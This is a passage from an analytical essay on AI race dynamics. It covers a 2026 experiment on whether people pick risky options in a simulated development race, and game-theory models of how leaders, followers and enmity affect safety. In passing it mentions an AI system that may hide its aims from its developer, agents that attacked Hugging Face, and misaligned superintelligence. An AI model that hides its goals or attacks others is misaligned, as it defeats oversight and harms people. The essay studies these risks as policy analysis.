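All these models assume that developers calculate their interests correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested what people do when they face a similar choice. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each participant played a company in a race against one stranger.

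In every round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe moved them one and a half. Unsafe also paid more in each round, whatever the other player did. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player further ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

The winner then risked losing everything earned in the race. The risk grew with the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Players could see each other's choices, progress and accumulated risk.

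| Maximum risk | Participants in the analysis | Share of Unsafe choices after the first round |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% |
| 60% | 105 | 56% |
| 90% | 136 | 56% |

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would be more careful at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference. Players in a 10% group, which was added later, chose Unsafe more often by about a third of a standard deviation, a fairly small effect. People who took bigger gambles in a separate test weren't more likely to choose Unsafe in the race. More than half of all choices were Unsafe even at the highest risk, although two players who always chose Safe could have expected about 59 units each with no risk.

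The other player's behaviour was a better predictor. When a player had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if they saw the other player choose Unsafe. This fits the idea that carelessness spreads between competitors, but the two players influence each other throughout, so the figure doesn't prove that one caused the other's choice. In the analysis the researchers had planned in advance, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others, the effect was less than half as large and narrowly missed statistical significance.

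The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048) and lost significance when the researchers left out each player's first choice (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were estimated to choose it again slightly more often. The researchers looked for an effect of being ahead or behind only after their original predictions had failed.

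More importantly, the loser in the experiment was completely safe from the setback, whereas a misaligned superintelligence would harm both sides of an AI race. It is discouraging that people took the risk even though losing could have protected them. But a stranger playing for £2 has no safety team, no regulator and little time to think. The study is some evidence that people copy a careless rival, but very little evidence about how much risk a government or company would accept.

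### Whether the leader or the follower is the greater danger

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the follower is always less careful than the leader, but only the winner can cause a disaster. The follower does its harm by forcing the leader to hurry. A wider lead is then clearly good, because it lets the leader take more precautions.

The follower itself becomes dangerous once it has a chance of winning. Stafford and colleagues find that a follower that is only moderately hostile, or too weak for a gamble to succeed, avoids risky technology until it catches up. With such a follower, a close race is more dangerous than an uneven one. But a very hostile and fairly capable follower will cut corners to get ahead, and the shared risk then falls if it catches up.

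Widening a lead can make a race more dangerous before it makes it safer. A rival may see no need to gamble if it is level with the leader, or no point in gambling if it is hopelessly behind. Between those positions, it can be desperate enough to gamble and still close enough to win. DeepCent is in this position when it settles for a quick fix in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*.

Nobody knows how far behind a developer has to be to pose the most danger. A Chinese developer 12 months behind might have given up on winning by ordinary means, or it might be willing to automate its research with a system it doesn't trust. This is another reason to favor chip controls and good security over simply moving faster at home. A rival short of chips has less chance of winning by cutting corners, but it may still hope to win if it can steal the leader's weights.

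In the first model, enmity matters as much as the lead, so doubling the lead has the same effect as halving the enmity. Suppose that controls double the American lead from 0.2 to 0.4 but make China resentful enough to raise enmity from 0.4 to 0.8. The leader's safety would stay at 0.5. If enmity had risen only to 0.5, safety would have reached 0.8. People who want to widen the lead have given much more attention to measuring it than to enmity.

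### What the models leave out

In most of these models, developers know how safe their systems are. But a real leader deciding whether to pause has ambiguous warnings, and the suspect system may be hiding its aims. The leader can't choose a safety level of 0.5 and know that it has reached that level. Wanting to win may also lead it to believe that it has taken enough precautions.

The simplest model also assumes that each unit of safety slows a developer by the same amount and lowers the risk by the same amount. If developers take the most effective precautions first, a small lead reduces the risk more than the formula implies. For example, if the chance of avoiding disaster were the square root of the safety level, a leader with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1 would still choose a safety level of 0.2, but the chance of disaster would be 55% instead of 80%.

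Another limitation is that the follower in this model doesn't depend on the leader, whereas Chinese companies partly depend on American ones. If a slowdown held the follower back too, the leader could take more time for safety than its measured lead suggests. Gan doesn't let companies respond to a lead they can see, so his model is a poor guide to when a leader should give up some of its lead for safety.

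Most of the models also assume that the loser's system can't cause a disaster. OpenAI wasn't in first place when its agents attacked Hugging Face, so a developer can do damage without winning. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's choices also affect safety, the race becomes more dangerous because each side's own caution then does less to prevent a disaster.

Nobody has measured enmity between the United States and China. Armstrong and his co-authors leave out values above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's success. Bessent's statements about a Chinese victory would put American enmity at about 1, although a negotiator might put it much lower. With a lead of 0.2, the chance of disaster is 80% if enmity is 1 and zero if enmity is 0.2, so the model can be used to support almost any policy until somebody can estimate enmity.

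The pauses of 2026 are weak evidence against the bleakest predictions. OpenAI and Anthropic were almost level when both held back some of their training. With a lead that small and an enmity near 1, the formula predicts that they would take almost no precautions. They may be less hostile to each other than the United States and China are, or they may have been responding to things the models omit, such as employees threatening to leave and the embarrassment of a public accident. The pauses were only partial, so they show little about what either company would do if caution meant losing for good.
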